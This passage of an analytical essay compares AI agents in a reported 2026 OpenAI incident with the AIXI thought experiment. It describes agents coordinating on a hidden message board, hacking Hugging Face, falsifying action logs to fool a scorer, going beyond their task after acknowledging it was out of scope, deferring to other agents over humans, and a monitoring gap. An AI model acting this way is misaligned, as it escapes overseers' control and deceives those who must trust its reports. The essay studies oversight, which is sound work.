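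AIXI would not volunteer unless it expected more reward for doing so. OpenAI's agents may have learned during training to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to copies of themselves through an official tool. It found that in rare cases they had also learned to use improvised channels, which the training then reinforced.

This cooperation weakens the threat of shutdown. An agent that cares about the group's success still has something to gain when its own run is about to end. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. Switching off the first agent after the handover would have achieved little.

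According to OpenAI, agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, so smaller computing budgets would probably have kept many of them away. But an agent near the end of its budget had little to lose, which made it a good recruit for a dangerous experiment. To reduce this risk, overseers would have to limit what the agent can reach as well as how long it can run.

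### How far the agents considered people

The agents studied the scorer closely but seem to have seldom thought about people. They reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. The clearest cases involved Hugging Face, where agents gave harmful uploads harmless-sounding descriptions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records were interested in falsifying the log of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they did this to fool the automated scorer.

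The agents also seldom thought of turning to people. METR searched all its records for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought it was not their task or saw no way to report it. Others reported problems to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto, although it was using a hacked computer at the time. But such scruples rarely changed the agents' behavior much. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned: "task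 impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR may have missed some concern about humans, because an agent can act on a thought it never writes down. But if METR's account is broadly right, the agents disregarded people in a way that AIXI would not. They focused on an automated scorer, part of which they had imagined, and gave little thought to the staff who could end the test.

The agents' reactions when people did intervene support this. On July 13 Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. One of them guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance and decided to wait until it recovered. Another posted on the message board that a credential had stopped working. In the examples METR gives, no agent treats the lockout as an action by an opponent.

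The agents took more interest in unexplained resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory. After one agent reported a reset, others tried to cause one deliberately, and at least one volunteer's run ended permanently. The agents first blamed memory errors, but dropped that theory when agents using little memory were also reset. Later they wrongly predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and set up automatic signals that would stop if the sender was reset.

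This resembles the thought experiment in which AIXI learns about an off button from gaps in its experience. The agents stored some of their notes on the message board, where a reset could not erase them. But they generally did not try to prevent resets, and many wanted to cause them, because a reset might restore a damaged target or remove incriminating entries from their records. They judged an interruption by its effect on the task, and were sometimes willing to be interrupted themselves.

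### How people stopped the agents

People stopped these agents, but did so late. The table combines the main events from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
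| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks ExploitGym |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

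Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest case. Staff had already traced the activity to OpenAI's agents and could have stopped the run 23 days before the company blocked the test, but they did not judge the activity serious enough. When OpenAI shut down the compromised service in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the importance of the message board. Agents started a new board the day after the tests resumed.

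The attack may have ended more by chance than by any decision. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them, since they had not been discussing a moment when many of their budgets would run out. The attack had already lost much of its strength when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

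The coordinators had become skilled attackers, but their sudden end suggests that they had made no effective preparations to keep themselves running. This differs from the usual prediction about a hacked AIXI, but it fits agents whose runs would end anyway once they succeeded.

OpenAI had to remove what the agents had created as well as the agents themselves. In the first hours of July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that carried their messages. The day before, agents built on a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. An agent can thus make later agents harder to contain even after it has stopped running.

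OpenAI also had difficulty confirming that everything was off. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had shut down, but OpenAI later found another version, which it stopped on July 29. OpenAI does not describe any agent trying to prevent any of these shutdowns. METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13, so it provides no independent check on OpenAI's account of them.

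OpenAI has since changed its rules for such alerts. Staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also building a way to halt every test of a given kind at once. OpenAI says that if its new monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is made in hindsight about a known attack, and the monitoring would be much less useful if agents learned to hide their reasoning. The July agents did not seem to try to do this.

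### Pauses in training

Switching off an agent ends its current run. Pausing training temporarily halts a model's development, and withdrawing a release keeps the model from customers, although the company may still use it internally. After the attack, OpenAI ended runs and stopped training. It had no product to withdraw because it had never intended to release the main model involved. None of these measures cut funding, so they do not show how an agent would react to a funder's threat to withdraw.

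Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, a Romanian newspaper report, describes two halts in development within three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the second came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

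The September pause lasted 11 days. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. Before that, it had teams of agents test its defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

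A pause, like the off button in the earlier thought experiment, would matter to an agent like AIXI only through what people changed during it. A short pause is therefore a weak threat, but it can be valuable for reducing an agent's chance of a successful attack, provided that people find the important weaknesses before they resume.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several other vulnerabilities on October 22, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

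Overseers also have to know what an agent has done before they can respond. In the July attack, the victim announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered the government's national health system, though he said it had not compromised any sensitive information. OpenAI also disclosed that it was examining cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A threat to shut down any agent that misbehaves means little when overseers discover the misbehaviour only months later, long after the run has ended.

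A developer's willingness to stop also depends on whether its rivals might continue. The heads of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have both called for slower development, according to Adevărul. President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to exchange information about the dangers of AI, but then said that the United States would not slow down, because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop its most advanced work for days or weeks after its agents have escaped control. Both times, the agents had done nothing to prevent the pause, and a longer one would have given OpenAI's competitors more time to catch up.
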